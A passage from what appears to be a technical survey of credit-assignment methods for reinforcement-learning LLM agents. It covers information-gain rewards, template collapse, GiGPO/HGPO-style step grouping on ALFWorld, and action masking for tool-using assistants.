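
Cutting an attempt short removes its bad ending but doesn't directly reward a good question. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, describe how an agent can remain bad at both asking questions and using the answers, because a good question earns credit only if the agent uses the reply, and the agent can learn to use replies only if its questions get useful ones.

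To test this, they kept the agent's questions the same but used a better method to update the beliefs. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with the final reward. In a medical task where the agent questions a simulated patient, they also replaced every reply with "unknown". This lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 30.5% before training, but only from 61.0% to 55.5% after it. Training had improved the agent's accuracy while making the agent depend less on the patient's replies.

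Their remedy, AREW, keeps the outcome reward unchanged and moves credit between the turns of an attempt. If two questions brought new information and one did not, each useful question gets a bonus of λ/2 and the useless one gets a penalty of λ, where λ now sets the strength of the adjustment. A fuller version also credits belief updates that raise the agent's stated confidence in the true answer, so it needs that answer during training. AREW beat ordinary PPO in 27 of 28 comparisons. In one preference game, the fuller version raised the score from 18.3 to 80.3.

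The size of that gain is uncertain. When the researchers gave the agent the wrong signal 10% of the time, the score fell from 80.3 to 40.0, but with 20% wrong signals it was 65.0. More errors should not help, so the results probably vary by tens of points from run to run.

### Rewards for gaining information

Another option is to use the fall in −log b(s*) as the reward. In the number game above, the four replies would earn 0.98, 0.81, 0.69 and 0.69, which add up to the initial 3.18. A good question then gets credit immediately, even if the attempt fails, and a GRPO group in which every attempt fails still provides a learning signal. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last beliefs, so an agent gains nothing by becoming confused and then recovering. (Agent-BRACE also gave feedback every turn, but on written claims. Comparing actions taken in the same state is another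 way to assign credit within an attempt.)

CURIO, the method in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), rewards a conversational agent for turns that improve a prediction of the user's type. In simulated teaching conversations, the agent learned to ask about the user's type in its first turn. CURIO needs a known list of user types, but a search agent has no such list of possible answers.

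*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a list by using the model's own probabilities. After each search, it appends the true answer to the text so far and calculates the average log-probability the model gives the answer's tokens. The reward for that turn is the increase in this average since the previous turn. The final answer earns a separate reward for its overlap with the true answer. On question-answering benchmarks, models trained with IGPO were more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone.

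These rewards are noisy even when the agent updates its beliefs perfectly. In the tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the correct side raises the belief in the truth from 0.50 to 0.85 and gives a reward of +0.53, while hearing it on the wrong side lowers that belief to 0.15 and gives −1.20. The average reward for listening is +0.27, but 15% of the time the agent receives a large penalty for a sensible action.

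A language model adds its own errors. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that a misleading document can make the measured gain negative, although the expected gain for a perfect Bayesian agent is never negative. If the model misreads a helpful document, IGPO penalizes the search that found it. Zou and colleagues found the same problem with outcome rewards.

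With IGPO, the reward for the same search also changes as the model trains. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by measuring the gain with a frozen reference model, and *TIPS* uses a separate teacher model. A fixed model makes the rewards more consistent, but it may reward the agent for finding a document that the agent can't yet use.

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar reward in Twenty Questions. The baseline was StarPO, here GRPO with one advantage for the whole attempt. With the belief reward and a separate advantage for each turn, success rose from 16.5% to 24.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 24.4% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The agents also stopped repeating questions sooner. Because the method changed both the reward and the advantage calculation, this comparison can't show how much each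 contributed.

Auzina and colleagues reward increases in belief but don't penalize decreases, which made training more stable. However, this means an agent can earn reward by becoming confused and then recovering. If its belief falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then returns to 0.2, it earns 0.69 before weighting, whereas it would earn nothing overall if decreases were penalized. A penalty for extra turns reduces the incentive to do this. Training worked best when they multiplied the belief reward by 0.1, and it collapsed at 0.5 or more.

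All these versions need the true answer during training. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), a model instead generates possible answers, and each question is rewarded according to how well it is expected to distinguish between them. The method adds an outcome reward because good questions alone don't guarantee a correct guess. *InfoPO* (2026) hides the feedback from a turn and measures how much this changes the agent's next action. Misleading feedback can also change an action, so the method combines this measure with the outcome reward, giving the measure more weight when the outcomes in a group barely differ.

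Information gain can also determine how to allocate computation. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) builds a tree of partial attempts and uses the gain to choose which ones to extend. T³ saves computation by abandoning stalled attempts. On circuit decoding, PPO with T³ needed about two-thirds as many tokens as PPO alone to reach a given reward.

### When training makes reasoning repetitive

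A belief trap ends with the attempt, but training can also teach a model bad habits that carry over to later attempts. *RAGEN* (2025) trained language agents on several small games and found that they often improved at first and then collapsed. Late in training, the model kept reusing the same lines of reasoning, which the paper calls an "Echo Trap". On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, PPO collapsed later than GRPO and scored higher. On Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, GRPO was more stable, probably because PPO relies on value estimates, which are hard to get right when moves have random results.

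Researchers often look for this kind of collapse by measuring entropy, which is high when a model's text varies a lot. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that entropy can miss it. In the number game, for instance, an agent might find a dozen ways to write that it will choose a guess that narrows down the options, whatever the replies were. Its reasoning varies but has nothing to do with the situation. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, then

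H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety for a single input, which is what researchers usually monitor. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. It can fall to zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

To estimate it, Wang and colleagues take a piece of reasoning, calculate its probability under each prompt in the batch, and check whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignores its input would pass this test 1.6% of the time. In their runs, this measure fell well before the success rate did, so it can give an early warning. The best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success across runs, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative. Since 0.39 is only a moderate correlation, a good score doesn't guarantee a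 good agent.

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn similar rewards. The advantages on these prompts are close to zero, but the usual terms that keep the model near its reference version and keep its text varied still apply at full strength. Those terms don't depend on whether the reasoning fits the input. Wang and colleagues propose training only on the prompts with the most reward variance. The variance is about twice as high when four of eight attempts succeed as when only one does.

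With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this filter raised the average of the best scores on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. Nearly all the gain came from Sokoban (12.9% to 28.9%) and Frozen Lake (67.0% to 77.9%). With GRPO, the average rose by 3.7 points, although the Frozen Lake score fell by 3.0 points. The filter also raised the mutual information, which is stronger evidence for the proposed cause than the correlation is.

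Reward variance is a good guide only if it reflects the agent's choices. When Wang and colleagues made the moves in Frozen Lake more random, the filter's advantage lasted up to 50% randomness and disappeared at 80%. At that level, two attempts could differ in reward simply because one agent slipped.

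## ALFWorld: finding which action in a household task earned the reward

In ALFWorld's simulated homes, the agent changes its surroundings by opening cabinets, carrying objects and heating food, whereas its questions in the guessing games never changed the hidden answer. It gets a single reward for the whole attempt, and researchers have used ALFWorld to test many methods for working out which actions earned that reward. Small trained models now complete nearly all of the tasks, but most of these methods compare actions in a way that partial observability can distort.

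### A home described in text

ALFWorld has 4,639 tasks of six kinds: putting an object somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, putting away two objects, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) includes part of an attempt at "clean some mug and put it in coffeemachine". At the seventh step, the agent has just reached a dining table, and its observation lists a cup, a plate, a potato and several other things, but no mug. The observation covers only the table, and the mug could be in any of ten cabinets.

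The prompt also lists the available actions. "Take cup 2 from diningtable 2" is listed while the agent is at that table and disappears when the agent walks to the fridge. Unlike the file-lock agent, this agent doesn't have to work out which actions are available now. But it still has to plan for actions that aren't available yet, since it must find a mug and carry it to a sink before it can clean it.

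Apart from the task and the step number, the prompt contains only the current observation and the last two observations and actions. If the agent saw a mug ten steps ago, the prompt no longer includes that observation. Some of the partial observability therefore comes from the prompt's short history rather than from the house.

An attempt can last 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. The agent earns a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, and loses 0.1 for each invalid action.

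Most of the same studies also use WebShop, a simulated shopping site with over 1.1 million products. The agent might have to find a heather-grey shirt in a given size for under $50. It searches and clicks until it buys something.

### Comparing actions taken at the same observation

One way to judge an action is to return to the step where the agent took it and try alternatives, but this takes a lot of computation. Eight attempts of 50 steps contain 400 steps, and running seven new continuations from each of those would take about 70,000 more steps.

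Feng and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, GiGPO, in May 2025. It uses comparisons that the eight attempts already contain. All eight start in the same house with the same task, so they often reach the same observation. An agent may also return to one several times within an attempt. In ALFWorld, over 65% of the distinct observations occurred more than once. GiGPO puts all steps with the same observation into a group, calculates the discounted return from each step on, and computes

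Adv(step) = (return from this step − average of the group) ÷ F

where F is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1. It then adds the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, with equal weight.

The discount of 0.95 makes this comparison more informative because an action gets more credit if success follows sooner. Without it, every step of a successful attempt would have the same return, since the only reward comes at the end.

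Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a page of search results in WebShop. One agent clicks the second item, which is wrong, goes back, clicks the correct first item and succeeds. Another agent clicks "next page" and eventually fails. If the reward is 1 and the purchase comes one step after the correct click, the three clicks on the results page compare as follows:

| Click | What happens next | Return | Return minus average |
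|---|---|---|---|
| Second item (wrong) | back, first item, purchase | 0.95³ = 0.857 | +0.25 |
| First item (correct) | purchase | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Next page | failure | 0 | −0.60 |

GiGPO ranks the clicks correctly, whereas GRPO gives the wrong click and the correct one the same credit because they belong to the same attempt. But GiGPO still reinforces the wrong click, giving it an advantage of +0.25, because its return includes the benefit of the correct click that followed. The wrong click only brings the agent back to the same page two steps later, so it is worth 0.95² times the value of the page. If the page is worth the group average of 0.60, the wrong click is worth 0.54 and its true advantage is −0.06. With F = 1, adding the whole-attempt advantage of ±0.5 puts the correct click only slightly ahead of the wrong one, at +0.85 against +0.75, and the third click at −1.10.

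The error shrinks as the agent improves. If nine of ten visits lead straight to the correct item and one goes through the wrong item first, the average return is 0.94 and the wrong click gets −0.08. Early in training, when failures are common, almost any action that comes before a success looks good.

GiGPO still worked much better than GRPO. On ALFWorld it raised success from 72.8% to 86.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.6% to 90.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model improved most on tasks with two objects, from 53.5% to 76.4%. On WebShop, the version with F = 1 raised success by 10.6 and 9.1 points. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration, or 0.15%. (The paper says 0.002%, apparently giving the fraction as a percentage.)

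The groups also change in size during training. Early on, more than 20% of them contained ten or more steps, because the agent often returned to the same state within an attempt. By iteration 140, most contained six to eight, or about one visit per attempt. Feng and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning a consistent policy. That consistency also leaves fewer different actions to compare. When all eight agents take the same action, that action can't explain any difference in their returns.

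### The same words after different histories

GiGPO treats two steps as comparable if the current text is the same, but under partial observability the same text can hide different states. Suppose the task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and four agents read that they have arrived at cabinet 1, which is closed. Two of them are carrying a hot mug and two have not found one yet:

| Agent | Holding the hot mug? | What it does | Return | Compared with all four | Compared with the same history |
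|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | opens cabinet 1 and puts the mug in | 0.95 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| B | yes | goes to cabinet 2, opens it and puts the mug in | 0.90 | +0.26 | −0.02 |
| C | no | opens cabinet 1 and later fails | 0 | −0.65 | −0.37 |
| D | no | goes to the countertop, finds a mug, heats it and puts it in cabinet 2 | 0.74 | +0.09 | +0.37 |

Agent B wasted a step, and agent D made the move that led to its success. But the comparison by current text gives B almost three times as much credit as D, because B already had the hot mug when it arrived.

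He, Feng and colleagues measured this problem in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (February 2026) and proposed a remedy, HGPO. They compared GiGPO's advantages with those from groups in which the recent observations also matched, and found notable differences. GRPO's advantages differed even more from those of the matched groups.

HGPO places each step in several groups. The loosest group requires only the same current observation, the next also requires the same previous observation, and so on up to K observations back. The final advantage is a weighted average of the group advantages, where the group matching k earlier observations gets a weight proportional to k + 1. With K = 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

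In the cabinet example, suppose A and B also share their two previous observations, as do C and D. HGPO divides each comparison by its group's standard deviation, so B gets about −0.72 and D about +0.87. Both values now have the right sign but the wrong size. In a group of two with different returns, this division always gives +1 and −1, so B is penalized nearly as much for one wasted step as C is for failing (−1.12).

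Matching on history makes the comparison fairer because the agent's action depends only on its prompt and a random draw. If two prompts are identical, the hidden contents of the house can't explain why one agent opened the cabinet and the other left. HGPO comes close to matching whole prompts, but it matches only the observations, while the prompts from Feng and colleagues also include earlier actions and the step number. The step number matters because an agent at step 48 has much worse prospects than one at step 8, even if the rest of the prompt is the same.

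### Bias and variance

Stricter groups are also smaller. In ALFWorld, He and colleagues report that 97% of steps shared their current observation with another step. When steps also had to match on one earlier observation, the share fell to 75%, with two to 52% and with four to 19%. Loose groups give biased estimates because they mix different situations, while strict groups give noisy estimates because they contain few steps. Training failed when the researchers used only the strictest groups.

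They analyze the trade-off with two formulas. If the group at level k has weight wₖ, bias bₖ and variance vₖ, then

bias = Σ wₖbₖ and variance = Σ wₖ²vₖ

The first formula is always true. The second requires the errors of the different groups to be uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the groups are nested and all use the same return for the step in question. With K = 2 and equally noisy groups, uncorrelated errors would cut the variance to 39% of a single group's, but perfectly correlated errors would not cut it at all. Even if the errors are correlated, the average is no noisier than its noisiest group. The analysis also assumes without proof that bias falls as more of the history matches.

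The experiments favor HGPO, though not everywhere. "Unseen" tasks in this table are ones unlike those in training:

| Method | 1.5B, seen | 1.5B, unseen | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 2 steps of history | 90.2 | 84.8 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| HGPO, 2 steps of history | 92.8 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 92.1 |
| GiGPO, 4 steps of history | 93.3 | 91.5 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| HGPO, 4 steps of history | 94.9 | 92.1 | 96.0 | 94.9 |

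On unseen tasks, the 1.5B model with two steps of history scores 5.4 points higher with HGPO than with GiGPO. But GiGPO gains 6.8 points when the agent sees four steps of history instead of two. The 7B model does no better on unseen tasks with HGPO than with GiGPO. Showing the agent more of its history may therefore help at least as much as grouping its steps more carefully.

The weights are also hard to choose. With two steps of history, equal weights did better on seen tasks than the default (94.3% against 92.8%), but with four steps they did worse (92.1% against 94.9%). This may be because the loosest groups become more biased as the agent's prompt contains more history that those groups ignore. It could also be chance, because the three random seeds varied only the testing, not the training.

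### Credit for good actions in failed attempts

Strict matching, which compares only steps with the same history, leaves many steps without a signal. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that this happened to 44.5% of ALFWorld steps and 33.7% of WebShop steps, because either no other step had the same history or all the returns were equal.

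GiGPO has a similar problem with failed attempts, where every return is zero apart from small penalties. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two failed attempts that reached the same closed cabinet. One agent opened it, as the task required, but went wrong later. The other entered "go to cabinet 1" although it was already there. GiGPO can give both actions the same low score when it compares them.

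Several methods fill these gaps by estimating a value for each observation. V(o) is the average discounted return over all visits to observation o, and the credit for an action is roughly

V(next observation) − V(current observation)

This is the surprise term from generalized advantage estimation, with averages from the current batch in place of a value network. If the average return is 0.5 from the state where the cabinet is closed and 0.8 from the state where it is open, opening it receives credit of +0.3, even in an attempt that fails.

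Fan and Liu's method, ProGPO, compares actions only when their histories match, and adds the change in V mainly where that comparison gives no signal. To estimate V, it combines averages from shorter and longer histories, giving more weight to groups with many visits and consistent returns. It also uses similar observations when a group is too small. With a 1.5B model, it completed 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.8% for the best other method that Fan and Liu ran themselves.

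*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces G2PO, which merges all eight attempts into one graph. Each distinct observation is a node, and each action is an edge from one node to the next. G2PO compares an action both with others from the same node and with every other action in the graph, so a step that makes a big difference to the task gets more credit than a slightly better choice at an unimportant moment. With this training, the 1.5B model completed 95.0% of ALFWorld tasks and the 7B model completed 96.9%.

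G2PO reintroduces the problem that HGPO was designed to solve. In the main experiments, observations with identical text belong to the same node, so agents with and without the hot mug share a node when they reach the closed cabinet. An agent that arrives empty-handed gets credit for reaching a place where others succeeded. Zheng and colleagues, who also match on exact text, acknowledge that such matching can be brittle under partial observability.

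Averages from a few visits can be misleading too. In the shopping example, the wrong item's page has a value of 0.90, because the only agent that visited it went on to succeed. The results page has a value of 0.60, so clicking "back" gets about −0.3 even though it was the right decision. More attempts would correct this, because in some of them the agent would open the wrong item and then fail.

PGPO's results suggest that the change in V can hurt performance unless its weight is adjusted. PGPO adds the change in V to GiGPO's step comparison but gives that change less weight on tasks that the agent already completes often. The 1.5B model scored 89.7% on seen tasks with GiGPO's step comparison alone. Adding the change in V at full weight lowered the score to 87.6%, while adding it with the reduced weight raised it to 93.0%.

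In *GAGPO*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead put the averages into the full formula for generalized advantage estimation, with λ = 0.8. An early action then gets credit from several later changes in V, not just the next one. Their comparison is fairer than most because they reran GRPO and GiGPO under the same settings. GAGPO beat GiGPO by 5.4 points with the 1.5B model and 6.8 points with the 7B model.

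### The best results on ALFWorld

Later work changed other parts of the method. GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps GiGPO's groups but adjusts the balance between credit for the whole attempt and credit for the step. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) combines a training curriculum with separate advantage terms. *TrajEvolve* (2026) evaluates actions in hindsight, once the outcome is known. It completed 92.2% of tasks with the 1.5B model, 5.5 percentage points more than GiGPO.

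All the results below use Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The last column gives the score for GiGPO that each study used for comparison, which shows how much the baseline itself varies:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | GiGPO in the same comparison, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.1 | 14.8 | 86.7 |
| PPO with a learned critic | 54.4 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 |
| ProGPO | 90.1 | not reported | 87.8 or less |
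| Reverse-to-forward curriculum | 90.1 | 96.1 | 86.7 |
| PGPO | 93.0 | 96.5 | 90.2 |
| GAGPO | 93.5 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| HGPO, 4 steps of history | 94.9 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| G2PO | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.7 |
| GACA | about 96.9 | about 98.2 | 93.3 |

GACA has the best results, 98.2% for the 7B model and 96.9% for the 1.5B model, going by its stated margins over HGPO. These scores come from one selected checkpoint, and selecting a checkpoint tends to raise the score. GACA's 1.5B model also trained for up to 300 updates, compared with 150 for the original GiGPO models. After 150 updates it scored 92.2%, below HGPO's final score.

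The table therefore doesn't show which method assigns credit best. GiGPO's own score rises from 86.7% to 93.3% with newer software and a longer history, a larger difference than most of the gaps between methods. Several studies also test on only 128 tasks at a time, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at a true success rate of 95%. Still, GACA and G2PO score well even though they group steps by their current text alone. Either grouping steps with different histories does little harm in ALFWorld, or other improvements make up for it.

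With scores this close to 100%, learning speed may be more informative. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its 1.5B model first reached 90% on unseen games after 120 training steps. GiGPO took 145 steps, and GRPO didn't reach 90% within 200. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), a method that gives credit for every useful step was ahead of GRPO and GiGPO at every check from iteration 10 to 110, in all three runs.

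Wang and colleagues report that much larger models do worse without training on these tasks, with Qwen3.5-397B scoring 71.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 53.1%. The comparison shows how much a small model gains from practice in the same kind of house. It doesn't show how a current frontier model would do, because neither of the larger models is among the strongest today.

ALFWorld's repetitive text also suits these methods. On AppWorld, where a 14-billion-parameter agent operates simulated apps by writing Python, G2PO reached 27.6%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO. The gain was probably small because different pieces of code rarely produce exactly the same results.

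### Critics, turn-level rewards and hindsight

A learned critic can read the whole history and estimate its value from similar ones, so it doesn't need exact repeats. In principle, it can tell an agent with a hot mug from one without. ArCHer (2024), an early method for agents with many turns, trains a critic to value whole turns and uses its estimates to train the model's choice of tokens within each turn. Bi-Level GAE also calculates advantages for turns and then for tokens. However, the critic has to learn these values from the same sparse rewards, and it takes extra memory and tuning. In Feng and colleagues' tests, PPO with a critic was 18 points behind GRPO with the 1.5B model but almost 3 points ahead with the 7B one. Critics may therefore become more useful as models grow, although PPO was slightly behind GRPO in He and colleagues' rerun with the 7B model.

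Turn-level rewards, such as the information rewards in the guessing games or a judge's score for each action, give feedback before an attempt ends. An agent can learn from them even when every attempt fails, but somebody has to decide what counts as progress. Zhang warns that scores from judges and critics are only predictions of an action's effect until researchers check them against what happens when the agent continues. Truncation, as in T³, removes the steps after an agent has lost track, so they don't have to be scored.

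Hindsight methods start from the outcome and ask how much more common an action is among successes. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | action) ÷ P(success) = P(action | success) ÷ P(action)

Suppose agents open the cabinet in 20% of all visits but in 40% of the visits that lead to success. Success is then twice as likely after opening it as overall. But this doesn't prove that opening the cabinet helped. If agents mostly open it when they are already carrying the hot mug, carrying the mug may explain both the action and the success.

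### When the record can't show whether an action helped

Zhang's hidden coin, which selects action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, shows how badly such a comparison can go wrong. Two different worlds fit a record in which every trial succeeds:

| | Action 1 on heads | Action 1 on tails | Action 0 on heads | Action 0 on tails | True effect of choosing action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds | +1/2 |
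| World 2 | succeeds | fails | succeeds | succeeds | −1/2 |

Choosing action 1 instead of action 0 raises the chance of success from 50% to 100% in World 1 and lowers it from 100% to 50% in World 2, so the log doesn't even determine whether the credit for action 1 is positive or negative.

GiGPO can create the same problem by ignoring history that is in the log. Suppose agents with the hot mug always open the cabinet, agents without it always leave, and both groups succeed. The mug then affects the comparison as the coin did. HGPO can separate the two groups, but then every agent in a group has taken the same action and there is nothing to compare. Zhang states two conditions for learning an action's effect from logs. The first is that, among the cases compared, the choice of action must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, which is often untrue in loose groups like GiGPO's.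 The second is that both actions must occur among those cases, and in strict groups like HGPO's they often don't.

Of the 42 credit-assignment methods Zhang examined in detail, only 10 include a mechanism that responds to partial observability, while 32 address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps and 19 the difficulty of replaying a situation. These counts describe what the methods try to do, not whether they succeed. They are also only a rough guide to the field, because the 42 papers were not a random sample and cover single-answer reasoning as well as agents.

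### Restoring the exact state

The most direct solution is to save the environment just before an action, then run that action and an alternative from the same point. In the cabinet example, the software would restore the house with the mug in the agent's hand, have the agent open the cabinet in some runs and leave in others, and let the same policy finish each attempt. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that the two sets of runs otherwise follow the same rules. In the coin example, the method would try action 0 on heads, which immediately reveals which world is real.

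Restoring an earlier state means restoring everything that matters, and feeding the same text back to the model doesn't restore a website's database, or even the exact internal state from which the model was generating. This should be fairly easy in ALFWorld, because the simulator's responses are deterministic and replaying the same commands in the same house should lead to the same situation. A live website or someone's inbox usually can't be returned to an earlier state.

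Running the model takes most of the compute in a simulator. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time after opening the cabinet and 60% of the time after leaving, eight continuations of each action estimate the 10-point difference with a standard error of 24 points. Reducing that error to 5 points takes about 180 continuations of each action, for a single decision in a single attempt. In practice, a method can test only a selected few decisions.

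*VH-GPO* (2026) does this for groups in which every attempt failed, where GRPO has no outcome signal. It starts from a state the agent visited, has a second model suggest a correction, and checks that the task can then succeed. A frozen 1.5B model could suggest adequate corrections for a 7B agent, which completed the rest of the task itself. VH-GPO had the highest ALFWorld success rate of the methods compared at both model sizes, but it had to generate extra text.

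The result of comparing actions from a restored state also depends on which agent finishes the task from there. If the agent doesn't yet know how to put a mug in an open cabinet, opening the cabinet will appear useless. That estimate is correct for the agent at that moment, but it can change after further training.

A restored state also contains facts that the agent didn't know. In the tiger problem, if the restored state has the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door wins every time, so listening seems useless. We have to average over both positions of the tiger to see that opening a door without listening is worth −45. The same problem arises when a household agent goes straight to cabinet 3 and happens to find the mug there. GRPO and GiGPO reward that guess too, because all eight attempts in a group take place in the same house. Training on many houses averages out lucky guesses,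 but a method that tests only a few decisions has to sample them from many houses too, or it will teach the agent to guess where things are instead of looking for them.

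## Tool-using assistants: acting when tools, information or permission are missing

In ALFWorld, the prompt lists the available actions at every step. An assistant that manages bookings or calendars usually gets only a description of each tool, and can't tell from that whether a call will work now. The user may have left out the date, there may be no tool for the job, or company policy may require a manager's approval first. The assistant has to decide whether to go ahead, find out more or leave things as they are.

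### Masking unavailable actions

When an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and the set of available actions, A(s), is known, the usual solution is masking. The network gives every action a score, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Masking sets the scores of unavailable actions to minus infinity, so their probability is zero and the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities.

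Suppose an assistant can change a booking, ask the user a question or end the conversation, but the booking system is down. It asks, and asking has an advantage of +1. A policy-gradient update pushes the chosen action's score up by 1 minus its probability and pushes every other score down by that action's probability:

| Action | Probability, no mask | Probability, mask | Push on score, no mask | Push on score, mask |
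|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the booking (unavailable) | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Ask the user | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.70 | +0.25 |
| End the conversation | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

With the mask, changing the booking has zero probability whatever its score, so the score gets no gradient. The agent learns that asking is better than ending the conversation without learning to avoid booking changes, which it will need to make when the system is back up. The score can still drift, though, because all actions share most of the network's weights. The agent also doesn't learn when the action is unavailable, so if someone removes the mask after training, it may go back to trying the impossible change most of the time.

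An action mask can also leak information. If software computes it from the true state, the agent can select "take the key from the drawer" only when the key is there, so it can learn where the key is without looking.

### Actions that come and go at random

Masking deals with the current step, but a good plan must also allow for actions that may be missing later. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example that has two states. In the first state, the agent can stay or go to the second, and either choice earns 1/2. In the second, two actions, "up" and "down", both lead back to the first. "Down" is always available and earns 0, while "up" earns 1 but is available only with probability p.

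Going and returning earns 1/2 + p on average over two steps, and staying twice earns 1, so going is worthwhile only if p is above 1/2. A planner that assumes "up" is always available calculates a return of 1.5 and always goes, but at p = 0.2 it earns 0.7. Masking "up" when it is missing doesn't help, because by then the planner has already made the mistake of going.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that an agent needs only one ranking of the actions per state, from which it takes the highest-ranked action available. The agent therefore doesn't have to treat each combination of available actions as part of the state, which for 20 actions would mean over a million combinations. One ranking is enough because the value of taking an action doesn't depend on which alternatives were available. The proof assumes that the set of available actions is drawn at random on each visit, with probabilities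 that depend only on the current state. A busy server may fit that assumption, but a manager's refusal has to be part of the state, because asking again a second later will get the same answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) give a small example in which Q-learning restricted to the available actions diverges. The true value is 0, but the estimate starts at −5 and falls without limit. If Q-learning ignores the restriction, the estimate settles at −4 instead. They also derive a policy gradient that considers only the available actions, and prove that it converges, under standard conditions, to a point where the gradient is zero. The agent doesn't need to know how likely each action is to be available. PPO and GRPO are also policy-gradient methods, but the proof doesn't cover their clipping.

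### Commands written as text

A language model writes a command token by token, so there is no short list of whole commands to mask. It can write "change booking 4417" even if that booking doesn't exist.

The simplest remedy is to list the available commands in the prompt, but the model can still choose a command that isn't on the list. In one ALFWorld test described below, a partly trained agent did this 32% of the time. Listing every command also becomes impractical when a command can contain any date, name or message.

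Constrained output masks any token that would break the required format, so a field for a calendar role can contain "owner" but not "admin". This guarantees a well-formed call, but the model may still invent a value, such as a phone number. The constraint can even make this more likely if it forces the model to fill in a field it has no value for.

An agent can learn from penalties for failed commands, but only in an environment where failures do little harm. Developers can also train restraint directly, using situations where the right response is to ask or decline. Neither method guarantees good behavior, so the software that carries out the agent's commands should also enforce any rule the agent must never break.

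### A penalty for seeing the same thing again

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) tested a penalty of 1/40 of the success reward each time an agent receives an observation it has already seen in the same attempt. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every impossible command. The first such reply in an attempt is new and brings no penalty, but each later one does, even if a different command caused it.

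To isolate the effect, they trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with PPO for 100 steps, using the same settings and random seed. On scenes from training, the results were:

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Steps with a repeated observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Actions that were available | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Impossible actions after the first, per attempt | 9.87 | 4.65 |
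| Next action available after an impossible one | 47.2% | 59.9% |

In one unseen house, both agents picked up a mug that they had to cool. The penalized agent took it to the fridge and finished in eight steps. The other agent kept sending a command to go where it already was, and the environment returned "Nothing happens." on 31 of its 50 steps.

The difference is large, but each setting was run only once. The comparison was also made after 100 steps, so the penalty may have sped up learning without changing the final result.

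After 300 training steps, the penalized agent completed 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks. Dupty and colleagues also retrained GiGPO, which compares actions taken at the same observation. They report that the penalized agent took fewer repetitive steps than GiGPO (11.5% against 45.3%) and fewer invalid actions (2.8% against 4.1%), and that its average attempt was shorter (22 steps against 32). The gap in repetition was smaller in their more detailed record of 128 attempts, where observations repeated on 8.7% of the penalized agent's steps and 16.7% of GiGPO's. In that record, the penalized agent was no better at choosing available actions (97.4% against 98.0%), but it was less likely to repeat a command that had already failed. Such repeats made up 24% of its impossible actions and 51% of GiGPO's. On unseen scenes, the penalized agent completed 94.5% of tasks and GiGPO completed 82.8%.

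The penalty makes sense only if a repeated observation adds no information. That is mostly true in ALFWorld, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. In the tiger problem, a second sound from the same side is useful evidence, so the penalty would discourage sensible listening. It would also discourage an assistant from checking again whether a manager has approved a request. A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward made training unstable, and a penalty of 1/100 had no effect.

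### One booking request in five situations

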